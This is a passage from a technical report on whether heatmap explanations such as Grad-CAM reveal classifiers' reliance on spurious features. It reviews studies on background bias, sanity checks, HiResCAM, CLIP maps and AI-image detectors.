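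Heat on the background can also be an error in the map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) measures such errors using artificial images of circles, squares and triangles on top of crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The backgrounds for all six classes come from the same pool, so they can't predict the class, and the paper counts any heat on them as an error. On ordinary photographs, such heat could also be accurate, because the classifier may have used the background.

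A classifier may also rely on a feature that shows no heat. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives an example using a photograph of a person with a tennis racket. When the researchers hid the person, the classifier no longer detected the racket, and when they hid the racket instead, it still detected one. Yet a viewer might conclude from the photograph's saliency map (a plain gradient map, not Grad-CAM) that the classifier ignored the person.

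### Testing one suspected feature

The easiest test is to measure accuracy separately on photographs that break the usual pairing of feature and label. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels, and its test set has 2,000 photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 931 of 950 correct (98%) | 15 of 50 correct (30%) |
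| Camel | 20 of 50 correct (40%) | 931 of 950 correct (98%) |

The classifier gets 1,897 photographs right, about 95%. On the 100 photographs with the unusual background, it gets only 35 right, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing. If all four combinations of class and background were equally common, its accuracy would be 66.5%.

This test requires someone to label the backgrounds as well as the animals, which can take some judgement. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022) sorts the validation images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image collections, into eight groups by background colour. The labellers needed written rules, such as choosing the colour that covers the most area around the object, even if another might seem to fill more of the picture. The test also needs enough photographs of the rare combinations. With 50 photographs of cows on sand, the margin of error on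 the 30% is about 13 points either way, which is small next to a gap of 68 points, but five photographs would be too few to learn much from.

Researchers who plant a feature in a dataset can test whether a classifier relies on it by making it disagree with the label in every test image. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays in which patches of noise indicated the label. When the researchers reversed the link between patch and label, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the classifier had ignored the patches, and fallen to about 50% if it had guessed at random, so it must have followed the patches every time.

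*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a similar reversal with 4,096 artificial pictures of four types of vehicle in four settings, such as urban and off-road. In the training images, each pair of vehicle types shares two settings, and in the test images the pairs swap settings. A classifier that relied only on the setting could be right half the time in training by guessing between the two vehicle types found there, but in the test it would always choose from the wrong pair.

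In natural photographs, a gap in accuracy may have causes other than the background. Cows on sand may be smaller in the frame than cows on grass, or stand in harsher light. Editing the photographs rules out most of these causes. The engineer replaces the grass behind a cow with sand and leaves the cow untouched. If the classifier's answer changes to "camel", the size of the cow can't be the reason, because it is the same in both versions. But editing leaves marks, such as hard edges around the cow, so the engineer should also replace the grass with different grass. If the answer changes as often as it did with sand, the edges are probably the cause. The effect of adding a feature, measured over many images, can also serve as a "spurious score" for a classifier.

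Retraining gives the strongest evidence that the dataset caused the problem. The engineer trains one classifier on the lopsided collection and another on a collection where cows and camels stand equally often on grass and sand, keeping everything else the same. If only the first misclassifies cows on sand, the lopsided data caused the failure. Rebalancing the doctor and nurse photographs was a rough version of this test, and the five mixtures of hospital data in the pneumonia study were a more careful one. But retraining produces new classifiers, so checking a classifier already in use still requires the first two tests.

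### SPIRE: testing thousands of pairs

Plumb and colleagues automated the editing test with a method called SPIRE, which requires no heatmap. They used COCO, the image collection used in the captioning study, because it includes the outline of every labelled object. For each pair of objects, such as a tennis racket and a person, SPIRE takes the images that contain both, hides the second object and counts how often the classifier's prediction about the first changes. For rackets, hiding the people changed the prediction 63% of the time.

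To hide an object, SPIRE covers its bounding box with grey, except where the box overlaps the main object. It can also fill the object's exact outline with a plausible background. To add an object, it cuts one out of another photograph and pastes it in.

Of about 2,700 object pairs with at least 25 training images, SPIRE found 29 in which hiding the second object changed the classifier's answer at least 40% of the time. Some are easy to guess, such as forks and dining tables. Others are negative associations, such as the classifier having learned that a cat makes a tie less likely. The most surprising pairs are hardly correlated. People appear in 54% of the images with toothbrushes and in 54% of all images, but the classifier still relied on people to detect toothbrushes. A strong correlation also does not always create a dependency. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues gradually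 strengthened the correlation in 13 pairs, and for five of them the classifier lost little or no accuracy on balanced data. Counting how often objects appear together in the training data would therefore miss some real dependencies and raise some false alarms.

Some of the 63% may be a reaction to the grey box itself, which is unusual in a photograph. As a check, in unedited photographs the classifier detected 86.6% of the rackets when people were present and only 41.2% when they were not. The two results have different weaknesses, so together they are strong evidence.

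To repair the classifier, SPIRE adds edited images to the training data until the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket. Hiding people only in photographs with rackets would create a new spurious feature, because every grey box would then come with a racket. SPIRE is therefore designed to make edited images equally common with and without rackets. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic set of 200 images, described here in terms of rackets and people, and compare SPIRE with an earlier method, QCEC, which hides one of the two objects at random.

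| Image contains | Original | After SPIRE | After QCEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After QCEC, 62% of the images with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of those without, so the presence of a person can still help a classifier predict a racket. After SPIRE, both figures are 50%.

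In the full COCO collection, most objects are rare, and filling all four groups equally would require a flood of edited images. For positively correlated pairs, SPIRE instead makes $\delta$ copies in which it hides the person and $\delta$ in which it hides the racket. Write $B$, $R$, $P$ and $N$ for the original numbers of images with both, only a racket, only a person and neither. SPIRE chooses $\delta$ so that

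$$\frac{B}{B + P + \delta} = \frac{R + \delta}{R + N + \delta}$$

The left side is the share of images with a person that also contain a racket, and the right side is the same share for images without a person.

The repair only partly worked. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. Averaged over the pairs that SPIRE had found, it rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data but fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. The gap in accuracy between images of the main object with and without its companion shrank by only about 14%. SPIRE did much better when it had a single strong dependency to remove. In a task of telling runways from streets, hiding the aeroplanes changed the answer for 50.7% of the runway images, and the repair raised average precision on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2.

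SPIRE needs someone to outline the objects first, so it would not have found the source tag on the horse photographs unless someone had already labelled the tags. People also still have to decide which dependencies are faults.

### Traffic signs with and without a telling background

Measuring how reliably heat on the background indicates a real dependence requires classifiers whose training data differ only in whether the background is informative. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered six artificial datasets of this kind for *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. Each contains 82 kinds of German traffic sign, with 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three of the datasets, each sign appears in its most likely real-world setting, such as the countryside for a wildlife warning or a town for a warning about children. In the other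 three, the surroundings are random. Within each group, the datasets differ in how much the camera angle varies.

They trained three networks on each dataset and measured how much of the attribution fell on the sign, using Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a method that scores patches of the image. These are the average shares for the datasets with a fixed frontal camera:

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random background | Kernel SHAP, informative background | Grad-CAM, random background | Grad-CAM, informative background |
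|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

If background heat is a good signal, networks trained with informative backgrounds should have less of their attribution on the sign. Across the three camera settings, this held in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, so background heat carried some information in comparisons between two copies of the same network.

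The share of attribution outside the sign was useless for comparing different networks. With random backgrounds, which carry no information about the sign, Grad-CAM put 8% of the attribution outside the sign for ResNet50 and 45% for ConvNeXt-Small. An auditor who saw only those two figures would probably suspect, wrongly, that ConvNeXt-Small was relying on the background to classify signs.

The size of the heatmap shift was also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Training with informative backgrounds lowered the Grad-CAM share on the sign by 13 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and raised it by 4 for ConvNeXt-Small, but the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy. Switching from test images with matching backgrounds to ones with random backgrounds lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy by 0.11 points and ConvNeXt-Small's by 0.09. Both lost 0.05 points on the same switch even when trained on random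 backgrounds, so the extra loss was only 0.06 and 0.04 points, or about 30 and 20 images out of 49,200.

Sielemann and colleagues also found an innocent reason for background heat. To see that a sign is triangular, a network has to compare its edge with whatever is behind it. When they trained ConvNeXt-Small on signs of only one shape, the share of Kernel SHAP attribution on the sign rose by 3 to 7 points, compared with about 2 points for making the backgrounds random. (The single-shape networks also had only 25 signs to tell apart instead of 82, which may explain part of the rise.)

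These networks were over 99% accurate whatever the background, so they could classify the signs with little help from it. On a harder task, with small or blurred signs, the same amount of background heat might accompany a much larger loss of accuracy. Still, the study undermines the common rule of judging a classifier healthy by whether its heat lies on the object.

### Searching for the feature in words

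A person looking at a heatmap has to guess which feature the classifier relies on and then design a test for it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates both steps with SAIA, a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can query the classifier, look at its highest-scoring images, and generate or edit pictures. It proposes an attribute, tests it and states a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then describes new images with and without the attribute, and an image generator produces them. If the classifier's scores for the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

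In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. New images then showed that the classifier scored bears highest when a child was playing with them, so SAIA redirected its search. A heatmap might have highlighted the child, but it couldn't have tested the two explanations against each other. SAIA can also name attributes that have no location, such as an object's colour or material.

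Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each built to depend on a known attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that lowers the score if the attribute is missing. When the dependence was strong, a language model used as a judge chose SAIA's descriptions over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

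A harder test used ten models with two attributes each. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when the model required both, but in only 20% when either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because a trained classifier may well accept either snow or pine trees as a sign of a wolf, and it would still rely on the trees after a repair that dealt only with the snow.

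SAIA also reported that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, recognizes teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, tested here as a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The pedestrian finding would matter a great deal if it holds on real streets, but the evidence comes largely from generated pictures. SAIA depends on the generator drawing the attribute without changing much else, and on the language model proposing the attribute in the first place. It did worse on unexpected dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds only to men, and Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors are the reason.

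*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs the classifier but none of its data. It adjusts the words of a prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier assigns strongly to one class. A language model captions 50 of these pictures, and a second copy of the model uses the captions to write a report on which features the classifier responds to and whether it seems biased. Unlike a heatmap, which explains one photograph, the report describes the whole class.

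To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. In one training set, men were overrepresented among the young and women among the old. In the other, the sexes were balanced. As part of a wider study, 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the reports from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.01. Reports on the biased classifier's two classes averaged 4.20 and 4.10, and reports on the balanced classifier's two classes averaged 3.89 and 3.88.

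These ratings are weak evidence of whether the reports help people find a bias, because the researchers had told the raters about the biases in the datasets, so they could recognize the right answer in a report. A blinded participant, who doesn't know which spurious feature might be present, would have to pick it out from the other biases the report suggests. That would be hard with the report on the biased classifier's younger class, which lists possible biases in skin tone and facial features, neither of which the researchers had planted, before it mentions a "slight focus" on men.

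The words DEXTER found were more useful for repair. For a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds, they were all backgrounds: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for one class and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the other. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the most errors. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 92.0%. Retraining requires the data, although finding the words does not. DEXTER also assumes that a short prompt can express the feature and that the generator can draw it, which seems unlikely for a faint trace of image compression.

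### Using the map to repair the classifier

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues keep the heatmap but replace the person who reads it. The method in their paper, *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, starts with maps from DeepLIFT-SHAP, which gives each pixel a share of the class score. It groups the positive shares into clusters by position and shows them to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, along with a short expert description of each class. GPT-4o judges whether each cluster covers something relevant, and the irrelevant clusters become a mask. Further training then adds a penalty to the usual objective:

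$$\lambda \sum_{n,i} \left( A_{ni} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

Here $A_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ of image $n$ lies under the mask and 0 otherwise, $x_{ni}$ is the pixel's value, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when small changes to masked pixels would change the output, so training pushes the classifier to ignore those pixels.

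One test used knee X-rays in which hospital tags appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The original classifier did badly on arthritic knees with a tag. The repair raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16 points over seven training runs, without lowering overall accuracy. The gain depended on which language model judged the clusters. It was 20 points with GPT-5, which was more accurate, and 9 points with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which was often wrong.

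The method saves experts from marking images one by one, but it assumes that the heatmap is faithful and that the spurious feature is separate from the object. It can also remove legitimate context. In photographs of skin lesions where the spurious feature was a coloured bandage, GPT-4o rejected clusters away from the lesion even when they contained no bandage. Koebler and colleagues see this as an advantage because it also removes shadows and reflections that nobody had described. That is reasonable for skin lesions, but it would be a mistake wherever the surroundings help with the diagnosis.

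Plumb and colleagues also warn that the effect of penalties of this kind may be too local. Making the output insensitive to small changes in a tag doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same when the whole tag is removed. The penalty also acts on gradients in the regions where the map was hot, so the map may improve more than the classifier does. Koebler and colleagues asked 18 people with a background in data science to compare maps from before and after the repair, and in 86% of cases they found the later map closer to what they expected. The gain in accuracy on the worst group is much better evidence that the classifier had changed.

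## When does a heatmap misrepresent the classifier?

A heatmap misrepresents a classifier when it highlights parts of the image that did not affect the score or leaves out parts that did. In the patch-covering test by Selvaraju and colleagues, the rank correlation between a patch's heat and its effect on the score was only 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

These correlations are weak. If two patches of a photograph are picked at random, the hotter one matters more to the score about 59% of the time with a correlation of 0.254 and about 56% of the time with 0.168, compared with 50% for a correlation of zero (assuming that heat and effect both roughly follow a bell curve). The correlation gives every patch equal weight, so the maps may do better than it suggests in the hottest region, where an engineer mainly looks. But Selvaraju and colleagues report only an average,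 which could come from modest agreement on every image or from good maps for some images and useless ones for others.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognize anything, so a heatmap that reflects the network's calculation should change too.

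"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" began with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 steps from the last layer to the first. After each step, it compared new maps with the originals, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity. A variant randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the training labels instead, so a picture of a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7. They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of these labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

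Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Even for the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation marked most of the digit as evidence. With two other gradient methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the last layers were random. But the outline of the bird in one test photograph remained visible, so a person could easily have missed the change.

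A heatmap can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing, because of how convolution responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny network made of one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all cells. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights over the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In an even patch of sky, the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along the edge of a bird, it may be active at only some positions, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings. This happens even with a random filter, so an untrained network's map still shows the bird's outline.

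Guided Grad-CAM failed because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* also points out. But Guided Grad-CAM shows that detail only where Grad-CAM has heat, so if the heat had moved to another part of the photograph, the detail should have moved too. It didn't, which suggests that much of the heat stayed over the bird.

On SSIM, a numerical measure that compares the local structure of two pictures, Grad-CAM maps of the scrambled Inception network also stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps of the two failing methods did. SSIM may overstate the similarity of maps this smooth. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but the pass was less clear-cut than that verdict suggests.

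*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes these checks depends on the images. In a photograph with one large object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks like these, highlighting the object that determined the label and producing maps that looked different from those of a random network.

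The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation might highlight the right object and still show detail inside it that the network never used. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradient over all the map's cells. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that this averaging can produce misleading heatmaps.

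Suppose a feature map responds to the colour blue. In one photograph, its value is 6 in the sky at the top left and 2 in the water at the bottom right. The network treats blue at the top as evidence for "aeroplane" and blue at the bottom as evidence against it, so the gradient is 1 for the sky and −1 for the water. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map even though the sky raised the score.

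| | Top left (sky) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right (water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map for blue | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient if water counts against "aeroplane" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell-by-cell product | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient if water is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 0.25) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell-by-cell product | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

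The lower half of the table shows the opposite error. When the water has no effect on the score, Grad-CAM still highlights it, because the sky's gradient has raised the weight of the whole feature map. Someone looking for dataset bias would wrongly suspect that the classifier depends on water.

The remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

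$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

Draelos and Carin prove that this is exact if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a network has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, and its class score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{k,i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for each cell is then its weight, so each term in the HiResCAM map is a term in the network's sum. The cells of the map add up to the class score minus the constant $b^c$. In the first example, the blue feature map contributes 6 − 2 = 4 to the score, and HiResCAM shows where both numbers come from.

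Averaging does no harm in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet-50, where HiResCAM gives the same picture as CAM and Grad-CAM. VGG-16 and AlexNet have three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between, so Grad-CAM's averaging can distort their maps, and HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover them either. The gradient in such a network describes the effect of a small change, but removing a whole object is a large change. The doctor and nurse classifier was a VGG-16, so the guarantee didn't apply to its maps.

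On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often produced bigger and rounder hot regions than HiResCAM. In one case, however, Grad-CAM highlighted only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the "potted plant" score. This second error is more dangerous when looking for bias, because it hides the classifier's use of the surroundings.

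### Small features

VGG-16 usually takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell of a 14 × 14 map corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square. A small watermark might fill less than one cell, and smoothly enlarging the map then spreads the watermark's heat over neighbouring cells.

The heat in a cell also doesn't necessarily come from the pixels that the cell covers. Each convolutional layer draws on a slightly wider area of the image than the layer before, and a single cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can depend on an area 196 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of that area usually matter most, but the heat could in principle come from something almost 100 pixels away. HiResCAM's guarantee has the same limit, because it applies to the cells of the feature maps, not the pixels of the photograph.

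Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, measured how much size matters. Schneider applied seven heatmap methods to CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to locate things like saints, beards and angels in two collections of art images. Schneider then drew a box around the largest hot region and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the area the two boxes covered together.

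All seven methods did worst on small objects, which fill less than 1% of the image, or about two cells of a 14 × 14 map. On ArtDL, one of the two collections, Grad-CAM located 11% of the small objects, 39% of the medium ones and 28% of the large ones. CLIP Surgery, a method designed for this network, located 21%, 49% and 75%. Grad-CAM and its variants Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM had the three lowest overall scores on both collections.

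These figures measure whether the heat lands on the object, so a low score can result from a flaw in the network rather than the heatmap method. In a painting of the crucifixion, the maps for "thief" were faint or inconsistent, and one method marked only the feet of one of the two thieves. Schneider suggests that CLIP has no stable representation of a thief that carries over to such paintings. If so, no method could produce a good map. Even a perfect map of a small object is often too hard to see at this resolution to be useful.

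### Features without a location

A feature of the whole photograph, such as its sharpness, has no single location for a heatmap to highlight, and display software can make the map more misleading. Suppose a classifier relies on average brightness, and the four quarters of an image contribute 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02 to the score. An accurate heatmap would be nearly uniform. But some software subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the range, which turns these numbers into 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The viewer then sees a hot spot in one corner and looks for an object there. The chest X-ray maps that highlighted the metal token were misleading in a similar way, since most of the image identified the hospital. Heatmaps have also failed in experiments where a blurred background predicted the label.

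Texture and colour cause a different problem when they belong to the object itself. A classifier might recognize horses by their shape, or it might have learned from a collection of mostly brown horses to treat a large brown patch as a horse. Both heatmaps would highlight the horse and reassure a viewer, but the second classifier would fail on white horses. A higher resolution wouldn't help, because the cue and the object are in the same place. Recolouring the horse and classifying it again would show whether the classifier relies on colour.

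### Blurred photographs

Poor image quality can also change a heatmap while the classifier's answer stays the same. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, made Grad-CAM maps for increasingly blurred copies of photographs. ("Bias" in the title means a systematic error in the image, such as blur, a colour shift or night lighting, not dataset bias.) The more they blurred an image, the more its map differed from that of the sharp original.

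In one photograph of a man with a fish, the map for "fish" highlights the fish when the picture is sharp. At moderate blur, the ordinary network still predicts "fish", but the map highlights the man or the background. The prediction changes to "dog" only at stronger blur. Training the network further on blurred images improved its predictions, but the maps stayed displaced.

Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it matches the map of the unblurred image, whereas this report has so far used the word for maps that reflect what the classifier computed. They acknowledge that the displaced map represents what is important to the network in the blurred image. It might reveal a real dependence, because photographs of caught fish often include the person who caught them, and a network that can no longer detect the fish might rely on the person instead. Hiding the man in the blurred photograph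 would test this.

Their solution is to train a network on blurred images with two main goals, which are to predict the right label and to produce a Grad-CAM map that matches an ordinary network's map of the sharp image. The training objective is

$$L = L_y + \omega_M L_M$$

where $L_y$ penalizes wrong labels, $L_M$ is the squared difference between the two maps and $\omega_M$ sets how much the maps count. In a further version, the network also estimates how blurred the image is. Zhang and colleagues report that this training improves both the predictions and the maps, which highlight the fish again.

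This is useful for someone who wants to see where the fish is, but it complicates an audit because the sharp image's map is now a training target. If the ordinary network relied on a spurious feature, the new network learns to reproduce a map of that feature. If the ordinary network's map looked sensible, the new map will tend to look sensible too, whether or not the new network relies on the same things. More generally, a developer can train a model to produce reassuring maps regardless of what the model relies on.

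### Objects that are not in the picture

CLIP and similar vision-language models have no fixed list of classes. They turn an image and some text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score how well they match. A user can therefore ask for a heatmap of any word, including one for something that isn't in the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that highlight a dog when the user asks for "cat".

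They trace this to the overlap between text embeddings. Write $t_{\text{dog}}$ and $t_{\text{cat}}$ for the embeddings of the two words, scaled to length one, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. The embedding for "cat" then splits into a part that points in the same direction as "dog" and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; t_{\text{dog}} + r$$

Many heatmap methods are linear in the text embedding, at least approximately, so the map splits in the same way:

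$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_r$$

The map for "cat" thus contains a weaker copy of the map for "dog". If the cosine is 0.6, a region that adds 5 to the score for "dog" also adds 3 to the score for "cat", unless the rest of the "cat" map cancels it. After the software rescales each map to its own maximum, the two maps can look equally hot. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found an average cosine of 0.59. The lowest of the 499,500 values was 0.10, so every pair overlaps to some extent.

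The heatmaps described as hallucinations are accurate in one sense, because the dog raises CLIP's score for "cat", although it raises the score for "dog" more. But it is a mistake to read them as a sign that CLIP found a cat.

The amount of heat before rescaling partly indicates whether an object is present. Selvaraju and colleagues used it in a test on an ordinary classifier's five highest-scoring classes. A map counted as correct if its hottest point lay on the right object, or if the object was absent and the map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was correct 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% for a rival method, c-MWP. Bilgiç and colleagues report a related score for how well heat separates present from absent objects, with 50 equivalent to guessing. Grad-CAM scored 65.4 on CLIP and 67.1 on SigLIP, a similar network.

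Their method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the overlap before computing the map. A language model lists 40 concepts related to the requested word, and the method subtracts the part of the word's embedding that it shares with the most similar concepts. Grad-CAM's scores rose to 71.8 and 73.0, so the method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On SigLIP, maps for absent objects overlapped slightly more with the outlined objects than before, although maps for present objects improved by a larger amount.

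This correction could make dataset bias harder to find. The list of 40 concepts includes 15 objects or backgrounds that often appear in the same scenes as the requested concept, and for "wolf" these might well include snow. Removing what "wolf" shares with "snow" would reduce the heat on the snow, but CLIP would still use the original embedding, so snow would still raise its score for "wolf". The uncorrected map is therefore the better guide for an auditor, who wants to know what raised the score rather than where the wolf is.

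### Detectors of AI-generated images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector that separates real photographs in online shop reviews from AI-generated ones, a task in which the evidence has no clear location. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, they compared heatmaps to see whether they could justify the detector's decisions to a moderator.

The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained to spot generated images had learned the file format. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. On a measure that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms, the detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, but only 0.7254 after the generated images were converted to WebP. Compression leaves traces all over an image, so a heatmap would have had no particular region to highlight.

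Converting only the generated images before training did not solve the problem. The new detector gave generated images in their original format a median fake probability of 0.0004, apparently because it had learned to recognize the conversion. Applying the same final conversion to both classes worked much better, but 33% of images in a later test still crossed the detector's decision threshold under at least one of eight compression treatments.

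The researchers tested heatmaps on this last detector by blurring the highest-ranked regions in each map and measuring how far the detector's score fell. They compared this drop with the drop from blurring regions selected using a random map. They used 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area, and 60 fully generated images.

On the edited photographs, 12 of the 15 heatmap methods beat the random map. The three that did not were all related to Grad-CAM. On the generated images, eight methods beat the random map. Those three again did not, and a version of Grad-CAM adapted to transformers did worse than random. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, was among the best methods on both sets.

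This may be partly because the detector's image encoder is a vision transformer. A transformer mixes information between patches at every layer, so by the late layers the numbers stored for one patch may describe much of the image. A method that relies on each late-layer patch still representing its own location could then highlight almost any part of the image.

The ranking of methods is less certain than it appears from the figures. The comparison removed regions only by blurring them, which favors the occlusion maps because they were also made by blurring. On an earlier detector, filling regions with an average value instead of blurring them reversed the result for a whole family of methods. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the maps beat the random one on it. The sample of sixty generated images is also small. The failure of the Grad-CAM variants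 has therefore been shown for only one detector and one test, but it is a good reason to run such a test before showing anyone the map.

The researchers also knew which area of each edited photograph the editing tool was supposed to change, so they could compare the maps with that area as well as test their effect on the detector. Blurring the regions that occlusion marked lowered the detector's score far more than blurring random ones, but the occlusion maps scored only 0.256 for overlap with the edited area, compared with 0.170 for a random map. A plain blob in the centre of every image scored 0.462, so judging maps by overlap would favour the blob over occlusion, even though the blob was drawn without using the detector.

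## Do heatmaps help people judge which classifier or prediction to trust?

Even a faithful heatmap helps people decide what to trust only if they draw the right conclusion from it. They might use heatmaps to choose between two classifiers or to decide whether to accept a single prediction. Researchers have studied both uses, but some only asked people how much they trusted a classifier, while others checked whether that trust was justified.

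### VGG-16 against AlexNet

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could pick the better of two networks from their heatmaps alone. They fine-tuned VGG-16 and AlexNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, where VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people could not tell from the predictions which network was better.

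The study used 54 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photograph they rated, workers saw the predicted category and one map from each network, and scored how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other. A score of +2 meant that VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable, +1 meant slightly more reliable, and 0 meant the two seemed equally reliable. Negative scores favoured AlexNet. Each network appeared as "model 1" about half the time. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps can help users trust the network that generalizes better.

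The study had no condition without maps. In such a condition, with identical predictions and a random order, workers could only have guessed, and the average would have been close to zero. So the maps did lead workers to favour VGG-16, though it is much less clear what in the maps they were responding to.

Most of the workers' preference for VGG-16 already appeared with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so these maps can't show much of what VGG-16 had learned and AlexNet hadn't. They do depend on how a network is built. AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 filters that move four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's has 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, so VGG-16's maps probably look finer. Workers may have assumed that the network with the tidier maps was the better one. Showing people maps from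 untrained copies of both networks would test this, because if they still preferred VGG-16, its accuracy couldn't be the reason.

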